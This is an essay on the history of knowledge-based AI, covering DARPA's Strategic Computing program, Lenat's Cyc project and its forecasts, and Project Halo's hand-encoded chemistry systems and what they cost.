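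The market's move from specialized computers, such as those built to run LISP, to powerful general-purpose workstations hurt these companies as it had hurt the Japanese machines. Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and told both companies to expect no further money for their tools. He had argued that expert systems worked through clever programming for one narrow subject, without general principles that would apply to others. The companies' failure is weak evidence that nobody could have built such a tool, because both were inexperienced and a sceptical manager cut their work short.

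Even a successful tool would have removed only part of the work, as PUFF's builders had found when they reused MYCIN's engine.

The program's target for the number of rules fell by as much as two-thirds as the work went on, while its target for speed barely moved. Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's chief scientist, wrote in 1987 that the program was aiming for 10,000 rules or more and a speedup of at least a hundredfold. From 1983 speeds, that would mean 5,000 to 10,000 rules a second. By 1992 he had stopped forecasting speeds and complained instead that the field had no theory of how to organise a growing rule base so that people could still understand it. Digital had run into that difficulty with XCON, which passed 10,000 rules in 1989 without any special hardware from Strategic Computing.

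### What the three applications became

DARPA moved the vehicle's first public test up to May 1985. The vehicle had to drive slowly along a kilometre of mostly straight paved road, and could drive blind for up to a quarter of the way. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, had little time, so it used parts it could buy, including a simple image processor and small Intel computers. Roland and Shiman explain that the software's "Reasoning" component did little reasoning and mostly checked whether the latest picture of the road was consistent with earlier ones. The test needed few rules, so it did not require a 6,500-rule expert system.

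In 1987 Strategic Computing's Autonomous Land Vehicle crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at roughly 3 km/h, though the plan had called for speeds of up to 60 km/h. Of all the program's AI work, vision benefited least from more computing power. The new machines could process the images, but nobody had algorithms that interpreted them with anything like human speed and accuracy. Carnegie Mellon University had worked on road following for DARPA, and in 1989 Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network there to steer from camera images, so nobody had to write rules for recognizing a road.

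The pilot's associate combined five expert systems, which planned the mission, monitored the aircraft's condition, assessed the situation, chose tactics and communicated with the pilot. It got as far as flight simulators. The Navy took a more practical approach to its system for the Pacific Fleet. The builders set up a test room near the fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Officers used the programs there and told the builders what to fix, much as Digital's experts had corrected XCON. This work depended more on the officers' time than on a machine that could run 10 billion instructions a second.

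Better methods could also substitute for faster hardware. A document released by the CIA describes BATTLE, a program built at a separate Navy AI centre to assign weapons to targets. Its builders improved the rules of thumb that guided its search, which cut the time to work out one allocation from over 45 minutes to less than a second. That is a speedup of at least 2,700 times. If the speed of an affordable computer doubled every eighteen months, hardware alone would have taken about 17 years to match it.

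### Speech recognition

Speech recognition was the program's clearest success. DARPA had aimed for systems that, by 1992, could recognize sentences from any speaker, with a 10,000-word vocabulary, natural grammar and moderate background noise. Roland and Shiman report that such systems were running by the end of the program, and think the extra computing power made a significant difference.

The methods were statistical. Researchers divided English into 48 basic sounds, plus silence, and used hidden Markov models to estimate how likely a stretch of recorded speech was to correspond to each sound. They also used statistics on which words tend to follow one another. "Right" and "write" sound the same, but a program that has counted many cases of "turn right" and hardly any of "turn write" will choose correctly after "turn". The program got its knowledge from recordings and text, so no knowledge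 engineer had to ask a linguist for a rule about this.

Comparing speech recognition with expert systems is informative because DARPA paid for both at the same time and expected both to benefit from faster machines. It isn't a clean experiment, since speech recognition is a single task with an obvious score, while "reason like a commander" covers many tasks and has no obvious score. But the comparison fits the difference between the methods. Faster machines helped speech recognition systems acquire knowledge, while in expert systems they mainly ran rules that people had already written.

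### How much the two programs tested

The people who worked on Strategic Computing can fairly argue that it did not fail. It met its speech targets, and its work on expert systems produced techniques that others used. Teknowledge's ABE was the basis for a prototype of a Pacific Fleet program and helped engineers assemble the pilot's associate. In 1991 the military began scheduling transport with DART, a planning program that grew out of DARPA's AI research. One widely repeated estimate is that by 1995 DART had saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. Such savings are hard to verify, and although DART planned shipments well, it was not a step towards general intelligence.

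Even so, both programs are good evidence against the idea that faster inference over hand-written rules would lead to general ability. Japan largely got its fast machines, and they were useful mainly for problems that people could state completely, such as algebra problems. Hayes-Roth, who had led one of DARPA's main attempts, wrote in 1993 that the current technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence", though he also thought such systems had a secure place in industry. However, nobody in either program wrote tens of thousands of good rules and ran them on a fast machine, so the programs showed how hard it was to fill a large rule base, but not what a full one could do.

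The record is much weaker evidence about forecasts that expected AI to come from other methods. Hans Moravec, for example, thought a human-like mind needed far more computing power than either program's machines had, so by his estimate they should have failed to produce one. A skeptic can still point out that both governments paid for software as well as hardware, and still did not get the missing methods on schedule. The statistical methods that worked for speech were already available when DARPA's plan appeared, but the planners had put expert systems at the centre of the program.

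## Cyc: forty years of writing down common sense

The Japanese and American programs never filled a very large knowledge base, so they could not test whether one would make a program less narrow. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford to start Cyc in 1984 to find out, and people were still adding to it when he died in 2023. He wanted to fix brittleness, and he agreed with an explanation of its cause that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had defended since 1958.

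### The patient with cholera

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, argued that expert systems were brittle and hard to extend beyond their original scope because they lacked common sense. His main example was MYCIN. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of untreated diarrhoea long before the two weeks ended.

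McCarthy traced the mistake to the list of things MYCIN's rules could refer to. The list included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death, so nobody could have written a rule that a cure is useless if the patient dies first. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, he adds that MYCIN had no information about the doctor it was advising, so it could not plan for what the doctor would do with the advice.

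McCarthy thought MYCIN could still be useful, because a doctor with common sense would know to treat the diarrhoea. When he asked specialists whether someone could sell MYCIN on cassettes for doctors' microcomputers, some approved as long as somebody kept it up to date. MYCIN did not cover the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, for example, because doctors understood the disease only after the program was finished. Others thought MYCIN was nowhere near ready, because it did not indicate when it had reached its limits.

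Lenat preferred more absurd cases. Liu's *Cyc*, a long and critical history of the project published in 2025, repeats several. In one, a medical program diagnoses a rusty car with reddish spots as having measles. In another, a researcher had recorded "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward", alongside a rule that anyone who falls into a river drowns unless they can swim or have friends to rescue them. The program concluded that gravity had drowned, because gravity could not swim and had no friends. Cyc made similar mistakes, once inferring that everyone in the world was Lenat's friend because everyone it had an entry for was.

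Lenat said in WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that in about 1983 he had noticed that a lack of common sense was holding back almost every branch of AI. It had held back his own work as well. His program AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for exploring mathematics. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to do. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it stalled too. Lenat concluded that a program would need a great deal of knowledge before it could learn much by itself.

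### The case for one large knowledge base

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed in *CYC* to build a single broad knowledge base that would ease brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. They worked at MCC, a research consortium that American technology companies set up in Austin, Texas.

Cyc's creators argued that ordinary expert systems are brittle because they lack the general knowledge and analogies that people fall back on when their expertise fails. General knowledge is less powerful than expertise but covers more cases. It includes both encyclopedia facts and common sense, such as the fact that nothing can be in two places at once. People can also draw analogies from distant subjects, as when a doctor who is out of ideas thinks of a disease as an enemy to contain.

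They illustrated the cure with a medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has X. People find this rule sensible because they know what an interview is. The engine lacks that knowledge, so the rule is no more meaningful to it than "if function 83 of A, B and C returns D, then function 2 holds of B and C." The rule fails when patients lie, for example about insanity in the family. The usual remedy is to add an exception listing the subjects people lie about, and to revise the list as attitudes change.

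Cyc would instead derive the exceptions. When the expert enters the rule, the program asks what an interview question is, and the expert points to an existing entry, for querying. The rest is automatic:

1. Cyc follows the links upward. Querying is a kind of two-way communication, which is a kind of communication.
2. It collects the steps involved in all of these, such as sending a message and remembering a fact, and the conditions for each step to work. The listener has to understand the speaker, for instance, the speaker has to want to convey the message, and the memory has to be accurate.
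3. It negates each condition and proposes the results as exceptions to the medical rule.

This yields six exceptions. The patient may not have understood the question, wanted to tell the truth or remembered correctly, and the doctor may not have asked sincerely, understood the reply or remembered what it meant. Cyc could also rule out an insincere question from the doctor as unlikely, because doctors provide a service to patients. Whoever wrote the medical rule did not have to think about lying. The same entries would help any other program that asks people questions.

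The same method might have prevented the bakery program's mistake about rye. Suppose the knowledge base had an entry for rising dough, with the condition that the flour forms enough gluten to trap gas. Cyc could negate that condition and propose an exception for flours that form little gluten, even if the baker had never mentioned rye. But somebody would have had to enter the gluten condition first. Lenat and colleagues printed only the few entries their example needed, so the example does not show how many useless exceptions a full knowledge base would generate. They acknowledged that Cyc could continue into finer detail, such as deaf patients and noisy rooms, and that the exceptions would become less and less likely.

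Cyc's developers planned to ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck by copying and editing existing entries. If Cyc has no entry for patients, the expert copies the one for students, who are also people receiving a service, and changes what differs. A good match is rare when there are only a few hundred entries, but there usually is one among hundreds of thousands, so each new entry should take less work than the last. This was a bold prediction, since Digital was finding that XCON became harder to change as it grew.

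### Encoding an article about coke

The first article that Lenat's group encoded was a three-sentence encyclopedia entry on coke. It describes coke as a hard, grey, porous fuel with a high carbon content, left over when bituminous coal is heated without air, and used for extracting metals from ore in a blast furnace. The group recorded this in a frame, an entry for one concept with named slots for its properties:

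| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of | solid fuel |
| Colour | grey |
| Ingredients | mostly carbon |
| Hardness | high |
| Porosity | high |
| Used in | smelting |
| Left over from | coking |

The group then had to write frames for smelting, coking, heating, bituminous coal and every slot name. When they tested the result with questions, they found that "hardness: high" was a mistake, because coke is hard compared with coal but not compared with steel or diamonds. They had to replace it with a slot that compared coke with other solid fuels.

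Such choices came up often. The sentence "Grebes have small wings" can mean at least six things, including that the wings are short in centimetres, shorter than those of other water birds, or short compared with the rest of the grebe. The group decided the writer meant that grebes have smaller wings relative to their bodies than other water birds do. A person can settle this quickly, but only by understanding the sentence, which Cyc could not yet do.

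The next step was to move facts to the most general frame for which they were true. The frames for coking and smelting both described applying an operation to inputs under certain conditions, so the group moved that description to a frame for processes in general. It also moved nearly everything it had written about irrigation to a frame for transporting things. The group could then enter evaporation, clouds and rain quickly, because each also moves water from one place to another.

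Then the group wrote down what the article had left unstated. They recorded that half a lump of coke is still coke, that fuels belong together because of what people use them for rather than how they look, that a process leaves its residue where its inputs were, and that people run an industrial process because they value its products more than its inputs. Lenat and colleagues were surprised by how much of this knowledge was about economics and human motives, since the article was about a fuel.

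The last source of missing knowledge was the gap between one sentence and the next. The coke article had almost no such gaps, so the group used a pair of sentences from McCarthy in which Napoleon dies on St Helena and Wellington is saddened. A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To explain why anyone would have told him, the group had to describe people's curiosity and their wish to seem important, and then outline human goals in general. They found that such chains of explanation soon ended in basic facts about motives, economics and everyday physics. The plan's feasibility depended on this finding, which came from a few researchers working with a small number of articles.

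### The plan and its timetable

Lenat and colleagues planned to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia themselves, choosing articles as different from one another as possible. They expected this to produce about 10,000 frames, half of them for common-sense concepts. From 1988 to 1993, 10 to 50 less specialized workers would add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing. During those years the group would also connect Cyc to expert systems and language programs to see whether it improved them. Commercial products and work beyond the encyclopedia would come later in the 1990s.

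The Cyc team estimated that one worker could enter a paragraph a day, so the encyclopedia would take 150 person-years, or thirty people working for the five years allowed. The estimate assumed that later articles would need far fewer new common-sense frames. In 1985 each article required dozens, and the team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to one new frame for every ten articles.

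Cyc's founders gave computing power a small part in their plan. One of their stated assumptions was that "parallelism is not a panacea". They thought that using many processors to search faster was usually a poor substitute for knowing where to search, and they would turn to parallel machines only if Cyc became too slow to be useful and better rules of thumb could not fix it. Japan was then building machines with hundreds of processors on the opposite assumption. Cyc's founders thus agreed with the software-bottleneck objection, but they were optimistic about overcoming the bottleneck because they believed that AI had understood enough about representation and inference for years, and that "no one has sat down and done it."

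### From frames to microtheories

MCC gave the project an initial budget of $50 million, according to Copeland's 1997 paper, also called *CYC*. The group soon shifted its focus from the encyclopedia's contents to what its readers already knew. Lenat (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat; you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Children's books don't state these facts, so a program could not learn them by looking for sentences that do.

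Around 1990 the group also rewrote the knowledge base in CycL, a language that is a form of logic. It replaced frames, which record simple properties well but are awkward for statements such as "the baker believes that the supplier lied", or for arguments for and against a conclusion. Most entries in CycL, called assertions, are true by default, so more specific ones can override them. A person can enter that a dense crumb means a faulty loaf, and separately that a dense crumb is normal in rye bread, without creating a contradiction that would let the engine prove any statement.

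Besides defaults, a large knowledge base needs a way to hold statements that are true only at some times or for some people. "Socrates is alive" was true in 420 BC but is false today. Cyc's builders therefore divided its assertions into contexts called microtheories. One might cover Athens in the fifth century BC, and others might cover Christian belief, modern clothing or mortgages. Each microtheory has to be internally consistent but can contradict the others, and it inherits the assertions of any broader microtheory above it.

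Microtheories solved a problem, but they also added a step to entering knowledge. Liu quotes a study of the version of Cyc that the company licensed to researchers, which by 2010 had more than 20,000 microtheories, some fifty levels deep. A trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion, and the project needed tens of millions of assertions.

### When Cyc would learn by reading

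Lenat planned for people to enter knowledge by hand until Cyc understood text well enough to learn by reading, and he compared this manual work to priming a pump. Reading takes common sense because ordinary sentences leave so much out. In "the baker put the loaf in the oven after it had heated up", a reader knows that "it" is the oven because bakers heat ovens before they use them. If Cyc had this fact as an assertion, it could interpret the sentence and perhaps learn something else from it.

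The expected date kept moving. Most of the sizes and forecasts below come from Liu, who collected every figure that could be found in old papers, interviews and archived websites:

| Year | Assertions | What the builders expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | just starting | a one-volume encyclopedia encoded in about ten years |
| about 1990 | 1 million | enough knowledge by 1995 to learn mainly by reading |
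| 1995 | 1 million, in the new language | learning by reading and discovery within another ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2016 | 15 million | general knowledge finished, apart from specialist subjects |

The estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed also changed. In about 1990 the builders thought they had entered 0.1 percent of common sense and that Cyc would need 10 to 50 percent. If a million assertions were 0.1 percent, then 10 percent would be 100 million, but a 1991 magazine article put the turning point at about 10 million. Even 10 million would have been hard to reach in time, because the group estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including discussion and testing. At that rate, nine million more would have taken some 6,000 person-years.

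Liu estimates that by 2022 Cyc had about 30 million assertions and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about 60 assertions per person per working day, whereas a person spending 80 minutes on each could write only six. Many of the 30 million must therefore be simple facts or entries that people added in bulk, so the total is a poor measure of how much common sense Cyc has. One good rule can also replace millions of facts. For 10,000 groups of animals in a family tree, stating whether each pair overlaps would take nearly 50 million assertions, but a single rule that groups don't overlap unless one contains the other could replace them.

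The cost per assertion is a better test of the copy-and-edit prediction, though it has the same weakness. Liu estimates that it was about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. The fall may mean that copying and editing had begun to work, but Liu suggests that the later assertions were cheaper because they were mostly for clients, and a bank's written rules, for example, are easier to encode than common sense. A sevenfold fall is also small compared with the fall in the price of computing, which would have been about 100,000-fold between 1990 and 2015 if the price halved every eighteen months.

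### Pratt's visit, and the customers

Lenat's group left MCC in the mid-1990s and became a company, Cycorp. Shortly before, in 1994, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited and questioned Cyc himself. Stanford Magazine calls him one of the few independent experts to have done so, and he told the magazine that Cyc's knowledge and reasoning were not as good as advertised. *CYC: Building HAL*, a second-hand account on a University of New Mexico site, says that Pratt found Cyc very impressive as an experiment, but somewhat unstable and much less mature than he had been led to expect.

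Pratt's report described one visitor's short session with Cyc, which grew a great deal afterwards, but it mattered because there was little other evidence. In *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a later mailing-list exchange, one participant protested that if Pratt thought objective measures of progress were so important, he should create some. Another replied that Pratt was politely asking Lenat to stop making claims he could not support, and that Cyc, with half a million rules, had clearly not been able to apply common sense usefully in 1994. The burden of measuring progress seems to belong to the people making the forecasts. Their 1985 project plan called for this kind of test, in which builders attach Cyc to other programs and measure the improvement.

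Cycorp published little of that sort. Its papers mostly described ways of putting knowledge into Cyc, and Liu found no results on the public benchmarks that other AI researchers used. The company did enter one measured trial, Project Halo, in which three teams encoded part of a chemistry syllabus. It also released a subset of the knowledge base to the public from the early 2000s until 2017, and a fuller version to researchers until about 2019. Few people outside the company built on these releases, and academics who tried to do so complained that they were hard to use. But in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades and who considered them the most expressive available.

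Cycorp did find customers. Liu thinks that military and intelligence agencies probably supplied about half its money before 2010, and that it has supported itself through commercial work since 2016. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reported that Goldman Sachs was using Cyc for monitoring. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to find patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic. A doctor could type a request for patients who had a bacterial infection after a particular heart operation, and the program would list them and explain why it chose each one. Cycorp's partner company had to add medical knowledge and a new interface before this worked.

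These uses show that Cyc was good enough for some organisations to pay for it over many years, unlike most expert systems of the 1980s. They are much weaker evidence that its common-sense knowledge was useful. Ordinary expert systems and search tools can also find patients in a database, and Liu argues that everything Cycorp is known to have sold resembles what companies such as IBM and Oracle offer. One could settle the matter by running a client's system with and without Cyc's general knowledge and comparing the errors. If the general knowledge rarely changed an answer, the clients were buying a well-made expert system, and the 2,000 person-years spent on common sense had not made it noticeably less brittle for them.

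### What Lenat said at the end

Lenat did not think Cyc had failed. In 2016 he described its general part as finished and saw the remaining work as adding specialist knowledge in areas such as finance and cancer medicine. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) promotes Cyc as a system that reasons logically and can explain its answers, and argues that there is more to AI than machine learning. It puts less emphasis on when Cyc will be able to learn by reading.

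Lenat last made the case in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that appeared a month before Lenat's death in August 2023. The paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining itself, weighing arguments for and against a claim, and keeping track of context. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, gave fluent answers without reliably having these abilities. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two approaches, so that Cyc could check a language model's output and the model could suggest assertions for Cyc. Marcus wrote in his obituary of Lenat that they had tried for a year to write a longer paper but never finished it.

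In 1985 Lenat thought a program would need a large body of hand-entered common sense before it could get much out of text. By 2023 programs could read without it, and he proposed using the hand-entered knowledge to check them.

### Too little knowledge, the wrong form, or too slow

Cyc did not start to learn by itself, possibly because it still had too little knowledge, because its builders had written the knowledge down in an unsuitable form, or because its engine was too slow to use what it had. Someone with access to Cyc could tell these causes apart by checking each question it got wrong. If a necessary fact is missing, Cyc had too little knowledge. If a person cannot express the fact in CycL, or can do so only in a way that never leads to the answer, the form was unsuitable. If the answer follows from facts Cyc already has, but the engine stops before finding it, inference was too slow.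 Under the 1985 method, builders already tested each article with questions and added whatever was missing, so Cycorp could have counted how often each cause occurred, but it has not published such a count.

Through most of the project, Lenat's explanation was that Cyc needed more knowledge. This is hard to refute, because people have an enormous amount of common sense and nobody knows the total. But the 1985 paper described a way to check it. If new articles kept requiring new common-sense frames at an undiminished rate, the paper said, that would be an interesting finding about common sense, and the project might need another way of organising it. The published record does not include that rate. It does include a target that rose from an encyclopedia's worth of entries to 100 million assertions, which suggests that the builders repeatedly underestimated how much knowledge Cyc needed. At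 the historical growth rate, with the total doubling about every six years, Cyc would reach 100 million in about 2032.

The builders' own history is evidence that the way Cyc represented knowledge was at least part of the problem. They began by assuming that researchers already understood representation well enough, then replaced their frames with logic, added microtheories, and by Lenat's later count overcame about 150 technical obstacles before 1990. Copeland, a philosopher, was disappointed by how Cyc handled four old problems, including causation and the frame problem, which is the problem of how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. For example, a program needs some way to conclude that lighting an oven does not alter the flour. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of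 built-in knowledge about the world, but thinks Cyc showed that logic alone is not enough to hold it. Wolfram has a commercial interest in this view because he sells a rival way of encoding knowledge.

Lenat replied reasonably to one version of this criticism. He thought that a badly chosen set of categories requires extra entries but does not make the system wrong. A Japanese project similar to Cyc had divided the world first into things with souls and things without, and put large trees in the former group and small trees in the latter. Its builders then had to record twice that trees need water, which was only a nuisance. This reply works for facts that people can state, but it doesn't help if some of what people know never takes the form of statements, as Gaines argued about expertise. The 1985 plan had also deliberately left out knowledge of what things look like. People recognize a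 badly risen loaf partly by sight, and no choice of categories puts that ability into CycL.

Of the explanations, slow inference is the only problem that faster hardware could have eased, but as with XCON, a far faster machine lets an engine that tries every option look only a few steps further. Adding knowledge also lengthens the search, because the engine might try each new assertion about bread on a question about bread. A knowledge base can therefore become less able to answer questions as it grows, unless the engine also gets better at ignoring irrelevant assertions.

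Cyc's builders tried to speed up inference mainly through software. They kept a version of each assertion that people could read, and translated it into other forms suited to particular kinds of reasoning. To answer whether a rye loaf is food, a general logic engine might try everything Cyc has about loaves. A specialized engine that stores all the categories as a map follows the links from rye loaves to bread to food. The group had about 20 such engines by around 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that a logic able to express anything people can say in English normally makes inference much too slow, but claimed that the specialized engines had solved this and let Cyc reason in real time. No outsider has published measurements to check this claim.

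If their claim is right, slow inference was not what stopped Cyc in its later years. If it is wrong, faster machines might have made a difference, but probably not a large one, because the project ran for nearly four decades on computers that kept improving. Faster hardware could also have reduced the work of writing special engines, since a fast general engine needs fewer of them. It would not have shortened the 80 minutes that people needed to decide on a rule, write it and test it. Cyc was designed to get its knowledge from people until it could read, so before then it had no other material that extra computing power could help it learn from.

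## Project Halo: what it cost to encode a chemistry syllabus

Most figures for the effort needed to write knowledge by hand, such as Michie's two rules a week, are builders' recollections rather than planned measurements. Project Halo fixed the material, time and funding in advance, then tested the finished systems on an exam their builders had not seen. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, started the project in 2002 with a six-month pilot in chemistry. Its long-term goal was a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences.

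### Four months and an unseen exam

Vulcan paid roughly the same amount to three teams, from Cycorp, the German software company Ontoprise, and SRI International, a Californian research institute that worked with the University of Texas and Boeing. Each team had four months to encode about 70 pages of a college textbook, covering the quantities in chemical reactions, reactions in solution and chemical equilibrium. These topics are part of the Advanced Placement (AP) course, which American high-school students take for college credit. Vulcan chose pages that did not depend on diagrams or reasoning with uncertainty, so they suited hand-encoding.

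Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, describe how SRI's system answered a question about mixing solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. It had no stored answer, so it worked one out:

1. Both substances are ionic compounds, so they react by swapping partners.
2. The swap produces nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
3. According to a table in the textbook, nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water, so it settles out as a solid.

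The builders could not foresee every kind of question, so the system had to combine its chemistry knowledge in new ways. Most expert systems of the 1980s answered only one or two types of question.

At the end of the four months, Vulcan locked the systems away and released 100 questions with 168 separately marked parts. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their systems' formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor dropped information. Three chemistry professors then marked every answer independently, awarding up to one point each for correctness and explanation.

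| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Explanations | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Existing knowledge used | some general concepts | none | thousands of Cyc concepts |
| Chemists on the team | yes | no | no |
| Time to run the exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | over 12 hours |

SRI's score corresponds to about a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, which is enough for credit at some good universities and close to the average student's 2.82. Barker and colleagues note that the comparison is approximate, because the exam covered only part of the syllabus and used imitations of AP questions. Students also read the questions themselves, whereas the teams did this for their systems. Even so, the result was better than Vulcan had expected. Vulcan had privately set a high bar to expose the technology's weaknesses.

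### Eight days a page

SRI's team recorded 28 person-months of labour, or about eight working days for each page of the textbook. Specialists in representing knowledge spent about 4 person-months designing the basic structures, and chemists spent 6 condensing the textbook pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws. Knowledge engineers spent 15 encoding the list, and another engineer spent 3 writing templates for the explanations.

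In 1985 Lenat expected a worker to encode one paragraph a day. A textbook page has perhaps six to eight paragraphs, so SRI's pace nearly twenty years later was about the same. The comparison is rough because Lenat had encyclopedia articles and less specialized workers in mind, while SRI was encoding chemistry that involved many calculations.

Vulcan and the teams estimated the cost at around $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team. That is $25,000 per person-month for SRI. This is high for salaries alone, so the estimate probably includes overheads and other work, such as translating the exam.

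Angele, Moench and colleagues, who built Ontoprise's system, accept in *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry* (2003) that such knowledge bases appear too costly, but point out that encoding costs "just" ten times as much as writing the text. By that ratio, a page of textbook costs about $1,000 to write. But the encoding cost comes on top of the writing cost, and the resulting systems answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

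The cost per page shows what hand-encoding would imply on a larger scale. Suppose that every page costs the same as in the pilot, that no two books overlap, and that the result needs no upkeep:

| Material | Pages | Cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot | 70 | $700,000 | 2.3 person-years |
| A whole textbook | 1,000 | $10 million | 33 person-years |
| A small library of 10,000 books | 3 million | $30 billion | 100,000 person-years |

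Cyc's estimated $200 million would pay for 20 textbooks at this rate. The library figure is almost certainly too high, because books repeat one another and people get better at the work. If the average cost per page fell by a fifth each time the total number of pages doubled, the average after $N$ pages would be

$$10{,}000 \times 0.8^{\log_2 (N/70)}$$

dollars. For 3 million pages this is about $320, so the library would cost about $1 billion. The 20 percent is only an illustration, but it changes the bill thirtyfold. The cost of encoding a library therefore depends mostly on whether earlier work makes later work cheaper, as Lenat had predicted.

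### Why the systems lost marks

The systems lost some marks because they lacked knowledge that more labour would have supplied. All three teams ran out of time, and several had large gaps in their coverage of net ionic equations, which show only the particles that take part in a reaction.

Other mistakes came from modelling the chemistry incorrectly. SRI's knowledge engineers encoded a rule that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept electrons), which any chemist knows is false. They also assumed that a question asking for an ionic equation must be about chemicals in solution, but the exam included one about a chemical heated to 300 °C. The second mistake is an example of brittleness, because the assumption worked for the questions the builders had in mind. Barker and colleagues blame both mistakes on the engineers' lack of chemistry knowledge, which also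 made them slow.

The hardest questions exposed limits in the inference methods. One asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and the 3 in 3HNO₃. The first counts atoms in a molecule, and the second counts molecules. All the systems had enough knowledge to work this out, but none had a method for comparing two concepts and describing how they differ.

Another question asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's strength by its concentration and takes the square root, which gives the concentration of hydrogen ions:

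$$\sqrt{1.3\times10^{-10} \times 10^{-5}} \approx 3.6\times10^{-8}$$

This corresponds to a pH of about 7.4, which is impossible because an acid's pH has to be below 7. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions from the water, which in this solution outnumber those from the phenol. A full answer required a system to recognize that its own method had given an impossible result and explain why. All three systems failed badly on this question. *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, an account by the UT-Austin members of SRI's team, describes this inability to reflect on their own reasoning as one of the systems' most intriguing shortcomings.

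Faster computers would have done little about any of these failures. After the exam, SRI's team cut its system's running time from five hours to 38 minutes, mainly by debugging, but the running time had not affected its score. Cycorp's case is less clear, because its system crashed and then ran until Vulcan's time limit expired. Cycorp's improved version took about 27 hours, while Ontoprise's took nine minutes.

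### Did knowing more make the work easier?

Halo was also an accidental test of Lenat's prediction that a larger knowledge base is easier to extend. Ontoprise started from nothing, while Cycorp started from the 6,000 concepts in the public version of Cyc, added another 8,000 from the full version and created only 1,000 new ones. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others. Cycorp had the same time and similar funding but came last, and its team could not show any measurable advantage from the additional knowledge.

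Cycorp's supporters can fairly point to other differences. On multiple-choice questions, its system first tried to prove one option right and, if that failed, to rule out the others. It sometimes returned several letters, which earned no credit. On the questions that required detailed answers, it did slightly better than its rivals. The textbook pages were also self-contained, so general knowledge was less useful than it would be in, say, a hospital.

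SRI did best on the free-form questions, although some of them called for a little common sense, which should have favored Cyc. The organizers were surprised and suggested that Cycorp's engineers may have been unable to use what Cyc already contained. If so, the result doesn't show a fault in Cyc's knowledge, but it still counts against Lenat's prediction, because finding the relevant entries is part of the work of adding new ones.

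DARPA had studied the question more directly in its High Performance Knowledge Bases program, which ran from 1996 to 2000 and aimed to show that people could quickly build knowledge bases of more than 100,000 statements. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) appeals to Lenat's argument for giving programs general knowledge. In the program's first year, researchers measured how much builders reused existing knowledge. *Does prior knowledge facilitate the development of knowledge-based systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues) gives Lenat only qualified support, because it found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others and that several factors affected how much of it builders used.

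SRI's builders had spent several years on a library of general concepts, and they estimate that 10 to 20 percent of their final Halo chemistry knowledge base came from it. The most useful part covered properties and units of measurement, including unit conversion. Questions and laws often use different units, so nearly every calculation could use it.

Reuse also takes labour. In *Using Prior Knowledge*, Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000) needed five steps to build one knowledge base from parts of another: translation, comprehension, slicing, reformulation and merging. If the bakery wanted to reuse a brewery's entries on yeast, somebody would have to convert them into the bakery's language, work out what the brewers meant, cut out the part about yeast, rewrite it to suit dough, and join it to the existing rules. Understanding someone else's entries can take as long as writing new ones,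 particularly if there are thousands.

If a fraction $r$ of a new knowledge base comes from earlier work, and adapting an entry takes a fraction $a$ of the labour of writing it afresh, reuse saves $r(1-a)$ of the total labour. If $r$ is 15 percent, reuse saves 7.5 percent when adaptation takes half the labour of writing afresh, and 15 percent when it takes none. SRI's builders expected much of the general knowledge they had written for Halo to be reusable, so $r$ might rise in later projects. But it would have to rise a great deal to bring the saving close to the thirtyfold figure above.

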